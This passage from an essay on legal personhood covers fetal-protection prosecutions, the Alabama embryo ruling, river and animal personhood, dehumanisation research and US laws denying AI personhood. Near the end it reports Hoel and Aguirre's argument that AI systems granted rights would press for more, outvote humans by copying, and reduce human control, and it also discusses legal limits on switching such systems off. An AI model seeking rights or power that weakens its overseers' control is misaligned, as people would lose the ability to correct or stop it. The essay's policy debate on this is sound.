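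Thirty cases involved attempts to force medical treatment on women. In one, Laura Pemberton was in labour at home in Florida, hoping to avoid a second caesarean, when doctors decided that this endangered the fetus. A sheriff took her to hospital with her legs strapped together. A judge ordered the caesarean after a hearing at which lawyers argued for the fetus and nobody represented her. She later gave birth to three more children without surgery.

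No state legislature in this period had made it a crime to continue a pregnancy while using drugs, and appeal courts overwhelmingly rejected prosecutions of women for doing so. Prosecutors relied on laws written for other purposes, such as those against child abuse, and argued that the fetus was legally separate from the woman. Some took this idea from laws meant to protect pregnant women. Texas passed a Prenatal Protection Act in 2003 that made it a crime to harm a fetus. Three weeks after it took effect, a district attorney wrote to tell doctors in her county that they now had to report pregnant patients who used illegal drugs. The authorities charged more than fifty women before an appeal court held in 2006 that the Act did not authorise the charges.

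In National Review, Michael New objected that the study does not show that laws protecting the unborn endanger women. The study has no data from before 1973 and no statistical comparison of states with and without such laws. The cases peaked between 1989 and 1991, before many states passed new abortion restrictions, and clustered around particular hospitals and counties. New is right that nobody can estimate the laws' overall effect from these figures. The clustering suggests that local officials' attitudes mattered a lot, and many of them would have wanted to punish drug use under any law. But the Texas letter is direct evidence that a new status for the fetus gave at least one prosecutor a means she had not had before.

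Pregnancy Justice, a nonprofit that supports abortion rights, has published more recent counts. Kansas Press Association's *900+ women nationwide criminally charged for their conduct during pregnancies* (2026) reports its latest total of 902 women charged in the three years after June 2022, when the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. They faced 955 charges, including 876 for child abuse, neglect or endangerment, mostly because of drug use. Only 13 allegations concerned having, seeking or researching an abortion.

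That is about 300 women a year. Pregnancy Justice's *Pregnancy as a Crime* (2024) puts the total from 1973 to 2022 at just over 1,800 cases, or fewer than 40 a year, but warns that its researchers now have more resources to find cases, so part of the rise must reflect better searching. South Carolina's count went from 62 cases in the first two years after *Dobbs* to 381 in the first three, an increase of 319 that would be extraordinary if all the added cases came from the third year.

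Thirteen states have near-total abortion bans, but South Carolina, Oklahoma and Alabama account for 807 of the cases. Courts in all three have supported the idea that a fetus has the rights of a child. South Carolina's highest court, for example, held in 1997 that its child abuse law covered a viable fetus. This suggests that these prosecutions depend more on the status of the fetus under child protection law than on whether abortion is legal, though the three states may also have unusually determined prosecutors.

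### Frozen embryos in Alabama

According to Justia's summary of the case, a patient wandered into the storage room of a fertility clinic in Mobile, Alabama, in 2020, removed several frozen embryos and destroyed them. Three couples sued under an 1872 statute that lets parents claim damages for the wrongful death of a child. In February 2024 the Supreme Court of Alabama held in *LePage v. The Center for Reproductive Medicine, P.C.* that the statute covered embryos outside the womb. The Federalist Society's *IVF and the Original Meaning of "Minor Child"* (2024) notes that this 7–2 decision was the first of its kind in the United States.

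The ruling let the couples bring a claim for a serious loss, but other patients soon lost access to treatment when three major providers of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) paused it. The University of Alabama at Birmingham explained that its patients and doctors might face prosecution or punitive damages for following the normal standard of care (WSVN's *Days after Alabama's Supreme Court ruling that frozen embryos are children*). The ruling did not force clinics to stop, and two others told reporters that they would continue (the anti-abortion group Live Action's *Alabama fertility clinics halt IVF*).

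On 6 March legislators gave IVF providers and patients immunity from civil and criminal liability. WBHM's *Two Alabama IVF providers resume treatment under new law* reported that one of the three providers soon returned to full service and a second planned to restart. Few historical cases offer such good evidence of cause and effect, since treatment stopped within days of the ruling and resumed within days of its partial reversal. But the recovery was incomplete, as News From The States reported that the hospital in Mobile would end IVF after 2024 because of "litigation concerns".

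Fortune's *Alabama governor signs law protecting IVF providers* (2024) reports that legislators avoided deciding what legal status embryos should have. The law's immunity for providers may also leave a couple with no claim against a clinic that carelessly destroys their embryos.

### The case for protecting the unborn

Many people think these limits on freedom are justified because the unborn have a right to life. They argue that a human being exists from conception and develops continuously, so starting protection at viability or birth would be arbitrary. A newborn can't reason or look after itself either, yet the law punishes parents who neglect one. The philosopher Don Marquis argued in 1989 that killing is wrong mainly because it deprives the victim of a valuable future, which a fetus ordinarily has too. If this is correct, a legal duty on the mother is no more an unjust loss of freedom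 than the law against child neglect.

In the best-known reply, published in 1971, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that even if a fetus is a person, a right to life does not include a right to use somebody else's body. Her critics answer that parents owe their children more than strangers owe each other. Arrest figures cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what people owe the unborn.

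The counts bear on which laws would protect them, and opponents of abortion are divided about this. T. Russell Hunter, founder of Abolitionists Rising, wants the law to punish women who have abortions, and blames people who break the law for the investigation of miscarriages. Eric Scheidler of the Pro-Life Action League thinks such prosecutions would require "a police state". Most major anti-abortion groups also oppose prosecuting the women.

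Punishing pregnant women can also harm the fetuses it is meant to protect. Paltrow and Flavin report that doctors' organisations, including the American Medical Association, believe the threat of arrest keeps pregnant women away from medical care. Pregnancy Justice's *Pregnancy as a Crime* (2025) found that the information used against women came from a medical setting in 264 of 412 cases, which gives pregnant women a reason to fear telling a doctor the truth. In North Dakota, prosecutors charged Martina Greywind with endangering her fetus by inhaling paint fumes, then dropped the charge after she had an abortion.

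Some legal protections for the unborn also benefit women, without requiring any power over the pregnant woman. Laws against harming a fetus let courts punish a violent partner more heavily, and wrongful death claims compensate parents when someone else's carelessness ends a pregnancy.

### The Whanganui River

New Zealand created Te Awa Tupua, the legal person that includes the Whanganui River, in a 2017 Act that settled claims by Māori tribes along the river and recorded an apology. The tribes had contested the government's control of the river for well over a century. The Act also sets out their belief that they have an "inalienable connection" with the river and a responsibility for its health. The river's status strengthened the tribes' own legal position.

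New Zealand's Parliament protected other people with a savings clause, a provision that leaves named existing rights untouched. The clause covers private property, public access and navigation, existing water permits, and structures already in the river. People don't need consent from the river's two-person office to take water, although they may need it to use the riverbed. The office also has no general power to forbid activities that harm the river.

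The Act mainly affects future decisions. Officials deciding whether to permit a new dam, for instance, must take account of the river's status and state in writing how they did so. Up to 17 representatives of tribes, councils, tourism, farming and the electricity company Genesis Energy draw up a strategy for the river. Current users therefore have a say in new limits, but a later applicant might be refused a permit that an earlier one would have got.

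Some limits are immediate. The NZ Herald reported that the tribes planned to use a provision of the Act for the first time to reserve stretches of the river for their annual canoe journey. The reservations would apply only on the days the canoes passed through, and the organisers notified jetboat operators and other users. A tour company might lose a few days' business, and the tribes could practise a custom undisturbed.

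Other attempts to give nature rights were less careful. In 2019 voters in Toledo, Ohio, gave Lake Erie a right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve" and let any resident enforce it in court. A farm sued the next day because it could not tell whether spreading fertiliser had become illegal, and in 2020 a federal judge struck the law down as too vague. The New Zealand approach also has a drawback, because the savings clause that keeps existing water permits in force allows any damage they do to the river to continue.

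### Why the burdens differ

The table compares the effects of protection on people in four of these cases.

| Question | Animals in Belgium | Fetuses in the US | Frozen embryos in Alabama | Whanganui River |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people avoid the duty? | Yes, by not slaughtering | Not while pregnant | Yes, by not providing IVF | Usually, by using the river differently |
| Who enforces it? | Prosecutors | Prosecutors, sometimes hospitals through the courts | Parents who sue | Officials and the river's office |
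| What is the heaviest burden? | Prison | Prison or forced surgery | Damages, and fear of prosecution | Loss of a permit or of access |
| Did the law preserve existing freedoms? | No, it repealed an exemption | Sometimes, but not reliably | Only after the immunity law | Yes, in detail |

Belgium's criminal penalties are severe too, so penalties alone do not explain the difference. A slaughterer knows what the law requires and can comply, but a woman with an addiction may be unable to, and a woman who miscarries may have to prove that she did nothing wrong. The closer the protected interest is to someone's body, the more of that person's life officials have to examine to protect it.

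Savings clauses also need careful wording. Missouri's 1986 abortion law requires courts to interpret the state's other laws as recognising the rights of the unborn, and it contains a clause protecting pregnant women from punishment. Paltrow and Flavin found that prosecutors still used the law to justify arresting scores of pregnant women, including one who admitted to using marijuana once. In practice, the clause did not protect women from charges under the state's other laws.

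A law that protected an AI system's continued operation could create a conflict like those in the pregnancy cases if the system ran a device inside someone's body, such as a brain implant that controls seizures. A patient who wanted the implant switched off or removed might then need permission to make a decision about their own body. Legislators could prevent this by giving the patient's choice priority over any interest of the system, in both the AI law and other statutes.

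## Comparing humans with animals and machines

Giving a non-human more legal standing could change how people regard each other, even if no human's rights change. Scholars have predicted both good and bad effects. If a court declares a chimpanzee a person because it is intelligent, people who reason less well than a chimpanzee may seem to have a weaker claim to personhood. Or the ruling could make people more generous, since people who respect animals may be less inclined to despise foreigners.

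### Cupp's warning about mental ability

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American organisation long led by the lawyer Steven Wise, has sued on behalf of chimpanzees and elephants. It uses the argument from marginal cases. It argues that the law gives rights to some humans, such as infants and people with severe brain damage, who are less able to think and choose than an adult chimpanzee, so equality requires rights for the chimpanzee too.

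Cupp (2017), in *Cognitively Impaired Humans, Intelligent Animals, and Legal Personhood*, replies that this argument endangers disabled people, although its supporters want to protect them. He fears that once judges grant personhood for mental ability, courts and the public will increasingly associate the two. He does not expect immediate harm, but over many years they might come to see the least intelligent humans more as they now see animals. Cupp quotes the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe, who admired Wise's work but saw "genocidal and horrific" possibilities in treating the rights of infants and people with advanced Alzheimer's as something that others choose to grant.

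Wise answered that autonomy is sufficient for rights but not necessary. This logically meets the objection, because adding a way to qualify for rights does not exclude anyone who qualifies another way. But Wise also held that being human is not enough by itself, and Cupp asks what would then protect a child born permanently unconscious. If a dignity that depends on neither intelligence nor species protects the child, many animals might have that dignity too.

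Cupp bases personhood on membership in the human community. He shows that American courts have long protected people with little or no awareness. In 1992, the highest court in Massachusetts considered the case of Beth, an infant in an irreversible coma after a car accident. Her guardian argued that resuscitating a child with no awareness could not offend her dignity. The judges replied that she was owed the same respect as anyone else and upheld an order not to resuscitate her.

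A ruling for a chimpanzee would not change the reasoning in Beth's case, so her protection may be more secure than Cupp fears. Cupp answers that rights like hers are recent and not yet secure. In 1927, for example, the US Supreme Court let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck, whom the state had labelled "feeble-minded". That case supports his point, but it also shows that judges could rank people by supposed intelligence even when no animal had any prospect of personhood.

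### Chimpanzees and elephants in court

In *Lavery* (2014), a New York court ruled that a chimpanzee cannot be a legal person because it cannot bear duties. The Nonhuman Rights Project had asked for habeas corpus, the procedure by which a court examines whether someone's detention is lawful, for a chimpanzee named Tommy. The ruling largely followed an earlier article by Cupp. The judges answered the objection that some humans cannot bear duties either by saying that humans collectively can. This reasoning keeps disabled people who cannot bear duties within the law's protection, but only because other people can bear them.

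Eight years later, the state's highest court heard the case of Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo since 1977 and had shown signs of recognising herself in a mirror. The Nonhuman Rights Project wanted to move her to a sanctuary. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore (2022), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, wrote for a five-to-two majority that habeas corpus protects human beings "because they are humans", however intelligent an elephant may be. She repeated the argument about duties and added that nobody had offered a clear test for which species would qualify. The writ also normally leads to release, but the project was asking to move Happy from one form of captivity to another.

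DiFiore predicted an "enormous destabilizing impact on modern society" if Happy won, for example by disrupting property rights, farming, medical research, pet ownership and the use of service animals. A broad ruling could harm people who depend on service dogs, but Cupp fears a different effect, that disabled people would lose their own standing as persons.

Judge Rowan Wilson answered in dissent that courts had used habeas corpus for people whom the law treated as property or dependants. In 1772 an English court freed James Somerset, an enslaved man held on a ship bound for Jamaica. In 1860 New York's highest court upheld the release of eight enslaved people whose owner was passing through the state. Judges also used the writ to remove wives and children from abusive homes. Judge Jenny Rivera, the other dissenter, added an 1879 case in which the Ponca leader Standing Bear won his release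 even though the federal government argued that Native Americans were not "persons" under the law.

The majority called this an "odious comparison with concerning implications". Wilson had tried to address the danger himself. He opened his dissent with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man whom the Bronx Zoo displayed in its monkey house in 1906, and he criticised animal rights campaigns that likened farm animals to enslaved people. He and Rivera said they were showing only that judges had granted the writ to people without full legal rights, not equating anyone with an elephant. They were right that judges had done so, but everyone in those cases was a human being to whom the law had wrongly denied recognition, so the cases cannot settle whether an elephant has the same claim.

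Wilson's theory of rights is more worrying for disabled people than his use of history is. He argued that a being can have rights without being able to bear duties, and gave children and profoundly disabled adults as examples. Society grants them rights, he wrote, "simply because we, as a society, want to". That is almost exactly the position that alarmed Tribe, because a society that grants rights for this reason could stop wanting to. Wilson could have reached the same result for Happy by saying that human beings have rights regardless of what society wants, and that society may also choose to give some to elephants.

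In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar petition for five elderly elephants. Colorado's statute offers habeas corpus to "any person", which the judges took to mean any human being. They also held that the protection depends on being a person, not on passing a test of autonomy.

This is the safest reasoning in the three cases for people with cognitive disabilities, because their protection depends on neither their abilities nor anyone's duties. The Colorado Supreme Court also said that the legislature could extend the law to animals if it did so explicitly. Legislators could do this for elephants without mentioning intelligence, and disabled people would still qualify because they are human.

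Some courts elsewhere have ruled for animals. In 2017 Colombia's Supreme Court granted habeas corpus to a bear, though other judges later reversed the decision. In 2019 Colombia reformed adult guardianship, expanding disabled people's legal powers. This is weak evidence against Cupp's prediction, because it involves a single short-lived ruling and Cupp expects the process to take generations.

### Kymlicka's case against ranking

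The philosopher Will Kymlicka (2024), in *Rethinking Human Rights for a More-Than-Human World*, thinks the danger lies in ranking humans far above animals. He is concerned with dehumanisation, which means seeing other people as lacking distinctively human qualities such as guilt, curiosity or self-restraint. Few people today deny that immigrants or racial minorities belong to the human species, but someone who thinks a group acts only on impulse may see force as the only way to govern it.

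Kymlicka separates two reasons for insisting on a sharp line between humans and animals. Some thinkers believe in ranking humans above animals for its own sake. Jacques Maritain, a Catholic philosopher who helped develop the theory behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, wanted human rights to raise humanity above "animality". Others use the line as a defence. American civil rights campaigners, for instance, often stressed the special worth of human beings because racists had compared Black people to animals.

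The abstract of *Human rights without human supremacism* (Kymlicka, 2017) calls the defence of human rights "on the backs of animals" both "philosophically suspect and politically self-defeating". The strategy might backfire because, if "animal" means a being that people may use as they like, calling someone an animal is a way of saying that they have no rights. If animals had some protection, the insult would do less damage.

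Kymlicka would base human rights on people's basic interests and their vulnerability to harm, as the philosophers Henry Shue and James Nickel did in the 1980s. A person with a severe intellectual disability has an interest in food, safety and company, and does not have to pass a test to prove it. Kymlicka and Cupp therefore agree that human rights should not be based on intelligence. Cupp's approach covers a permanently unconscious child more easily than Kymlicka's, because such a child may have few interests that anyone could harm. Legislators can combine the two approaches by protecting every human being for being human, and animals because they can suffer.

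The claim that ranking humans above animals is self-defeating depends on evidence about how people behave. *Criminal animal abuse interconnectedness and human morality* accepts that different forms of oppression are somehow connected, but says many advocates of strong animal rights have "significantly overplayed" the point.

### Experiments on human-animal similarity

Much of Kymlicka's evidence comes from the Canadian psychologists Kimberly Costello and Gordon Hodson. In 2010 they published two studies of university students. In the first, students who saw less difference between humans and animals also attributed more human qualities to immigrants and viewed them more favourably. In the second, Costello and Hodson randomly assigned students to read different texts about humans and animals. Those who read that animals are like humans then saw immigrants as more fully human and were less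 prejudiced against them. Reading that humans are like animals did not have this effect.

The second study is much better evidence of cause than the first because it used random assignment. People who like hierarchy may look down on both animals and immigrants without either attitude causing the other. In 2014, Kristof Dhont and colleagues found that social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others, connects the two prejudices.

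Later work also found that the direction of the comparison matters. In three studies published in 2012, Brock Bastian and colleagues, including Costello and Hodson, found that comparing animals to humans increased people's moral concern for animals, and in one study for marginalised human groups as well. Comparing humans to animals had neither effect. This matters for the lawsuits because advocates can use the argument from marginal cases to make either comparison. They can say that an elephant grieves as people do, which raises the elephant's standing, or that a disabled man reasons less well than a chimpanzee, which compares a human to an animal to his disadvantage. The experiments give no reason to expect any good from the second kind of comparison.

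Kymlicka writes that researchers have "widely replicated" the link between ranking humans above animals and prejudice, "including among children". Costello and Hodson's 2014 study found that white children who believed in a wider gap between humans and animals attributed fewer human qualities to Black children. It measured beliefs the children already held, so it does not show what happens when adults teach children that humans are superior. Many of the other studies he cites also report correlations or apply the idea to new groups, so they support the general pattern but do not repeat the 2010 experiment. Kymlicka reports the direction of the effects but not their size, so readers can't tell how much reading such a text changes opinions.

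Other psychologists doubt that the usual questions measure dehumanisation. Researchers commonly ask how far a group has various human qualities, many of them attractive. In 2021 Florence Enock and colleagues added unpleasant human qualities, and participants attributed more of those to other groups than to their own. People who deny that immigrants are considerate may simply dislike them, without thinking them less than human.

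Even a large change in attitudes would not itself change legal protection. An immigrant's right to a hearing depends on legislators, judges and officials, and a student who feels warmer towards immigrants after reading an essay may not vote differently a year later.

### The rescue of Mary Ellen Wilson

The most popular evidence that concern for animals helps people is a child abuse case from 1874. Etta Wheeler, a church worker in New York, had heard about a girl named Mary Ellen Wilson, whose foster mother beat her and rarely let her outside. Wheeler asked the police and charities for help without success, then went to Henry Bergh, who had founded the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals in 1866. According to legend, Bergh convinced a judge that the girl was an animal, so that the animal cruelty law would protect her.

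According to the court record, however, Bergh's lawyer, Elbridge Gerry, obtained a warrant under the state's habeas corpus law, and Bergh said that he was acting as a private citizen, not as the society's president. Officers brought Mary Ellen to court. A jury convicted her foster mother of assault, and the judge sentenced the woman to a year in prison. The law therefore protected Mary Ellen as a human being, through a form of habeas corpus, which New York's judges later refused to grant to Happy the elephant.

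The law already protected children, as well as animals, from cruelty. In 1869, for instance, the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld the conviction of a father who had shut his blind son in a cold cellar. But children had no organisation that would look for such cases and take them to court. Gerry and Bergh helped to found one, the New York Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children, within months of the trial.

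The historian Susan Pearson's *The Rights of the Defenseless* (2011) shows that this was part of a wider pattern. Early in the twentieth century, nearly 200 of the 354 anti-cruelty organisations in the United States worked for both children and animals. Pearson argues that the reformers saw both as helpless beings whose suffering gave them a claim to protection, even though they remained dependent on parents or owners.

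Animal protection gave children a model for enforcing the law, along with some experienced campaigners. Child protection would probably have come without it, but perhaps later. Protecting animals did not automatically lead to protecting children. Britain had a society for animals from 1824 but none for children until 1883, when a Liverpool banker copied the one in New York. But the New York society's agents could take children from their parents, and many poor immigrant families feared them, much as wards have had reason to fear guardians.

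### Animal protection in Nazi Germany

Nazi Germany is the standard counterexample to the idea, which the New York story may suggest, that kindness to animals spreads to people. In April 1933 the new government required slaughterers to stun animals before killing them, which outlawed kosher slaughter. In August Hermann Göring threatened to send people who experimented on animals to concentration camps. A broad animal protection law passed in November made needless torment and rough mistreatment punishable by up to two years in prison, but allowed licensed experiments.

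In *Understanding Nazi Animal Protection and the Holocaust* (1992), Arnold Arluke and Boria Sax argue that the Nazis removed the moral boundary between humans and animals by regarding people as animals. Nazi ideology could then place some animals above some people. This sounds like what Cupp fears, but the example could also support Kymlicka. The Nazis believed in an extreme hierarchy, and calling Jews vermin was an effective insult because anyone was still allowed to kill vermin.

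Several facts count against the 1933 animal law as a cause of the Nazi persecution. The government began dismissing Jewish civil servants in April 1933 and passed a law for the forced sterilisation of disabled people in July, four months before the general law on animals. Britain had protected animals by law since 1822 without any comparable persecution. The persecution ended with Germany's defeat in 1945, but West Germany kept the animal law in force until it passed a new one in 1972.

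The ban on kosher slaughter is a separate matter because it directly took away a religious freedom. The Nazi regime was already hostile to Jews, and concern for animals gave it a respectable reason for a measure aimed at them. The German case therefore disproves the idea that people who are kind to animals will be kind to each other, but it doesn't show that protecting animals makes people cruel.

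### Human-like machines and attitudes to people

Cupp's argument is stronger for machines than for animals. Few humans have less mental ability than a chimpanzee, but AI systems already do better than most adults on many tests of reasoning. If personhood were based on reasoning ability, a machine could appear to have a stronger claim to it than most people. An AI status based on a narrow practical purpose, such as holding money to pay for accidents, would not invite that comparison.

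*AI-induced dehumanization* (2025), by Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill, reports experiments on whether human-like machines change how people see each other. After encountering machines that seemed to have social and emotional abilities, such as a dancing robot, participants tended to see the machines as more human and people as less so. They also became more willing to accept poor treatment of workers. Kim and McGill attribute these effects to people mentally placing humans and machines closer together. When a machine's abilities were clearly unlike a person's, participants kept the two categories apart and the effects did not appear.

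The result about workers bears more directly on legal protection than most findings in this field, since voters and managers who accept harsher working conditions may help to bring them about. But the participants were judging scenarios, not setting wages or voting on labour laws.

An earlier paper, *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray, 2020), found the opposite effect in six studies with 3,312 participants. Reminding people of robot workers made them less prejudiced against other races and religions, apparently because it drew attention to what all humans share. In a simulated economy, participants also paid members of different groups more equally. The findings may be compatible, because Jackson and colleagues presented robots as a group distinct from humanity, while Kim and McGill presented machines that seemed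 to share human feelings. If so, how companies and lawmakers describe AI could matter as much as what it can do. Competition for jobs could undo the benefit, since other research has linked worry about automation to hostility towards immigrants.

Both projects measured brief reactions, whereas Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) followed 183 people for three weeks in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned participants to spend ten minutes a day either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The two groups showed no significant difference in social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported that it had more influence on their dealings with family and friends, but this perception was not randomly assigned, so their personalities or circumstances might explain the link. Three weeks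 is also a short time for relationships to change.

Children may pick up habits from machines more readily. In a 2021 study of 22 children aged five to ten, Alexis Hiniker and colleagues had an on-screen character teach them to say "bungo" whenever it spoke too slowly. About two-thirds of the children later used the word on a parent who spoke slowly, often as a joke. When a researcher spoke slowly, fewer than one in five used it.

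## Laws that deny AI any legal status

Some American legislators want to stop the law from ever giving machines the same rank as people. In 2022 Tammy Nichols, a Republican in Idaho's House of Representatives, told a committee that personhood for rivers, trees and AI was making people's rights "coequal" to theirs. That year Idaho passed the first statute excluding AI from legal personhood. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that legislators have since introduced similar bills in 12 states, and that North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs.

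### What the texts forbid

Nichols's first bill denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", but she replaced it within a week. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, suggests she had noticed that humans are animals and companies are arguably inanimate objects. The final law specifies "nonhuman" animals, and a savings clause protects companies and other entities that Idaho recognised as legal persons before July 2022. Read literally, the clause leaves out every company formed since then. A court would probably apply it to every kind of company that existed by then, but a new kind, such as Delaware's proposed AIC, would have a weaker claim to protection.

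Utah's 2024 law, unlike Idaho's, defines personhood, as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or of any other person. It bars courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature from granting or recognising personhood for AI and a long list of other things, including weather and "an astronomical object".

AI Frontiers counts North Dakota's 2023 law as a ban, but Liebman points out that legislators replaced the prohibition with a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's statutes before they passed the bill.

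The newer bills focus on AI. Those in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would also declare in law that AI systems are not conscious. Ohio's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, bases this on the religious doctrine that only humans are made in God's image, and says AI will "forever and always be non-sentient". *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a bill with a more practical aim, proposed by Adrielle Camuel. Camuel is a Democrat, but Democrats in Idaho and Utah voted 34 to 3 against those states' exclusion statutes, while Republicans voted 162 to 5 in favour.

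| State | Stage | What the text does about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law, 2022 | Denies it personhood, without defining the term |
| North Dakota | Law, 2023 | Defines "person" for interpreting state statutes |
| Utah | Law, 2024 | Stops all state and local bodies from granting or recognising its personhood |
| Tennessee | Law | Denies it legal personhood |
| Missouri, Ohio, Wisconsin | Bills | Declare it non-sentient; bar it from marriage, property, corporate office and responsibility for harm |
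| Kentucky | Proposal, 2026 | Denies it personhood; stops defendants from using it as a shield from criminal liability |

### What the laws change

These laws have almost no immediate effect on AI, because AI systems already had no legal rights in these states. According to AI Frontiers, the main effect is to stop judges from recognising an AI as a person on their own initiative. Few judges seem likely to try, since courts in New York and Colorado have refused to recognise elephants as legal persons. Utah's legislature has also barred itself from granting AI personhood, but a later legislature can repeal that ban by an ordinary vote.

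The laws leave open whether AI is a product, a service or something else, which matters much more to people harmed by AI than whether it has legal status. Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, notes that Character.AI answered Megan Garcia's lawsuit partly by arguing that it provided a service, so product liability law did not apply. When the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his suicide, the company invoked the First Amendment and argued that it offers ChatGPT "as is" and that the boy had bypassed its safeguards. A law denying AI legal status would not have weakened any of these defences, because the companies raised them on their own behalf.

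Camuel's proposal addresses the problem more directly because it would restrict what defendants can argue. California already has a similar rule for civil cases, which prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously (Kalantry, 2025, *Legal Personhood of Potential People*). The rule protects victims without requiring anyone to decide what an AI system is.

The enacted laws also do not settle whether an AI agent may run a company, since the company would be the legal person and the agent would only make its decisions. Liebman cites the legal scholar Linda Halsey, who argues that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of companies that AI operates. The bills that bar AI from corporate office would go further, though a human director could still approve whatever the AI recommended.

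Utah's 2024 law has caused the clearest loss to people so far, though in a matter unrelated to AI. It prevents campaigners from winning legal personhood for the Great Salt Lake, which is drying up, by the route the Whanganui tribes took in New Zealand. A survey found that 60% of the state's residents supported giving the lake rights. Senator Michael Kennedy said legislators could still give it particular rights without calling it a person. But Utah defines personhood as having legal rights and obligations, so it is unclear how many rights the lake could have without counting as a person. The law took away an option the campaigners hoped to use but no protection they already had.

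### The case for refusal

Most opponents of AI personhood worry about responsibility. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale argue in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024) that machines are not the kind of thing that can have rights or be denied them. They think robot rights would protect the AI industry from accountability and would resemble corporate rights, which in their view have weakened workers, consumers and voters. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News.

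Kalantry, a law professor, adds that an injured person would do better to sue the developer, which will always have more money than it sets aside for its AI. Developers also do not need a liability shield to encourage them to invest, since they are already investing rapidly. These reasons are weaker against a status that leaves the developer liable, or one that protects an AI system's welfare without giving it assets.

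In the working paper *The Rights Monster*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, try to rule out nearly every legal status for AI (Hoel and Aguirre 2026). They consider two kinds of personhood and argue that the human kind belongs to a conscious subject that is unified, lasts over time and can feel both pleasure and pain. They think present AI systems are unlikely to be conscious because of how engineers build them. Even a conscious system would not qualify, they argue, because frontier systems increasingly work as swarms rather than as one lasting individual.

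The other kind is the personhood of companies, which does not require consciousness. Hoel and Aguirre object to giving it to AI because of the consequences. They conclude that almost any right would start a slide towards a "rights monster" that takes power away from people.

Hoel (2026) argues in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* that giving AI some rights would lead to more. People find it easier to see a mind in an AI system than in a company, and an AI system can argue for its own rights. Some systems would use their first rights to press for more. Developers can copy AI systems, so if AI could vote, it would soon outvote humanity. Running a company would also let AI use the rights that companies have already won, such as spending money on elections. Hoel's argument rests on the general claim that rights exist to free their holder from control, so every right for AI means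 less control for people.

### Does one right lead to the next?

Part of this argument has a precedent in the history of corporate rights. American corporations kept suing until judges granted them constitutional rights, and an AI system with its own money and standing in court could do the same.

An AI system with only welfare protection would have no money or legal standing. Animals have had welfare protection for two centuries and still cannot own property, sue or vote. AI systems can also argue for rights before they have any, so denying them a first right would not keep them out of the debate.

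Voting is the least convincing step. American corporations have had constitutional rights since 1809 but still cannot vote in national elections. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* distinguishes the "thin" personhood of companies and rivers, which mostly covers property, contracts and lawsuits, from the "thick" personhood of citizens, which includes political rights. Copied voters are a danger only with thick personhood. But the article also places free speech outside thin personhood, and American companies have won substantial free speech rights, which suggests that thin personhood can expand. The article adds that UFAIR, which campaigns for AI rights, is not asking for thin personhood.

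Hoel's argument about companies run by AI is stronger, because that step needs no further decision from a legislature or court. Still, a manager does not acquire the company's rights. A human chief executive who spends company money on a political campaign loses that power when dismissed. An AI manager would be in the same position as long as some person could dismiss it and was watching closely enough to do so.

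Giving an AI system rights does not always mean losing control of it. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, consider pausing a system in the hardest case, where the law treats it as a natural person with a right to go on existing. They find that in almost every situation that matters for safety, American law would let officials suspend the system if they stored its state and its weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that they could restart it later. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

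This answers the fear that rights would forbid people to switch a system off. It answers less well the fear that rights would slow people down, since a right to due process gives its holder, or a company acting for it, ways to contest what officials do. Hoel and Aguirre therefore have a mechanism for cases where an AI system would own property, go to court or manage a company without supervision. They assume one for "almost any" right.

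### The case for waiting

AI Frontiers agrees that today's language models probably should not be legal persons, but argues that legislators should not rule out every legal status for every future system. Making an AI system pay for harm, protecting its welfare and letting it vote are very different, but a general ban treats them all alike. Legislators who fear AI voters or AI marriages could ban those and leave other statuses open.

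Some options might protect people. If an advanced agent needed money and computing power to pursue its goals, for example, a judge could punish it by cutting off its access to computing, whether or not it felt anything. Utah's definition of personhood includes obligations as well as rights, so its law could interfere even with proposals to give AI agents duties but no rights. AI Frontiers is less persuasive when it suggests that voting might teach AI agents civic norms, because it also warns that one company could create huge numbers of voters by copying agents.

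The main concern in the article is that laws can be hard to undo. Idaho's legislators decided the question months before ChatGPT appeared, which is a fair example of deciding too early. But granting rights carries a greater risk of lock-in. A legislature can repeal a ban by an ordinary vote, while rights would be much harder to withdraw once AI systems, and the companies profiting from them, were using those rights and could defend them in court. Refusing AI powers such as owning property, and reconsidering later, is therefore the more reversible choice.

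Scientists disagree about whether AI could be conscious, and legislators in Ohio cannot settle the question by voting to declare that AI is not sentient. If evidence of AI suffering emerged, such a declaration would require courts to ignore it. These declarations also do nothing to keep companies responsible for harm, so legislators could drop them without making anyone less safe.

### Defining people by what they are not

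Liebman, who teaches animal law, thinks exclusion statutes can harm people as well as animals. These statutes describe a person only by listing what is not one. In his view, this turns everything on the list into something people may use as they like. Once a society has a category of beings that do not count, he argues, it is ready to put human beings in it. He quotes the philosopher Theodor Adorno, who linked pogroms to the thought that a wounded creature is "only an animal", and he points to politicians who call migrants animals.

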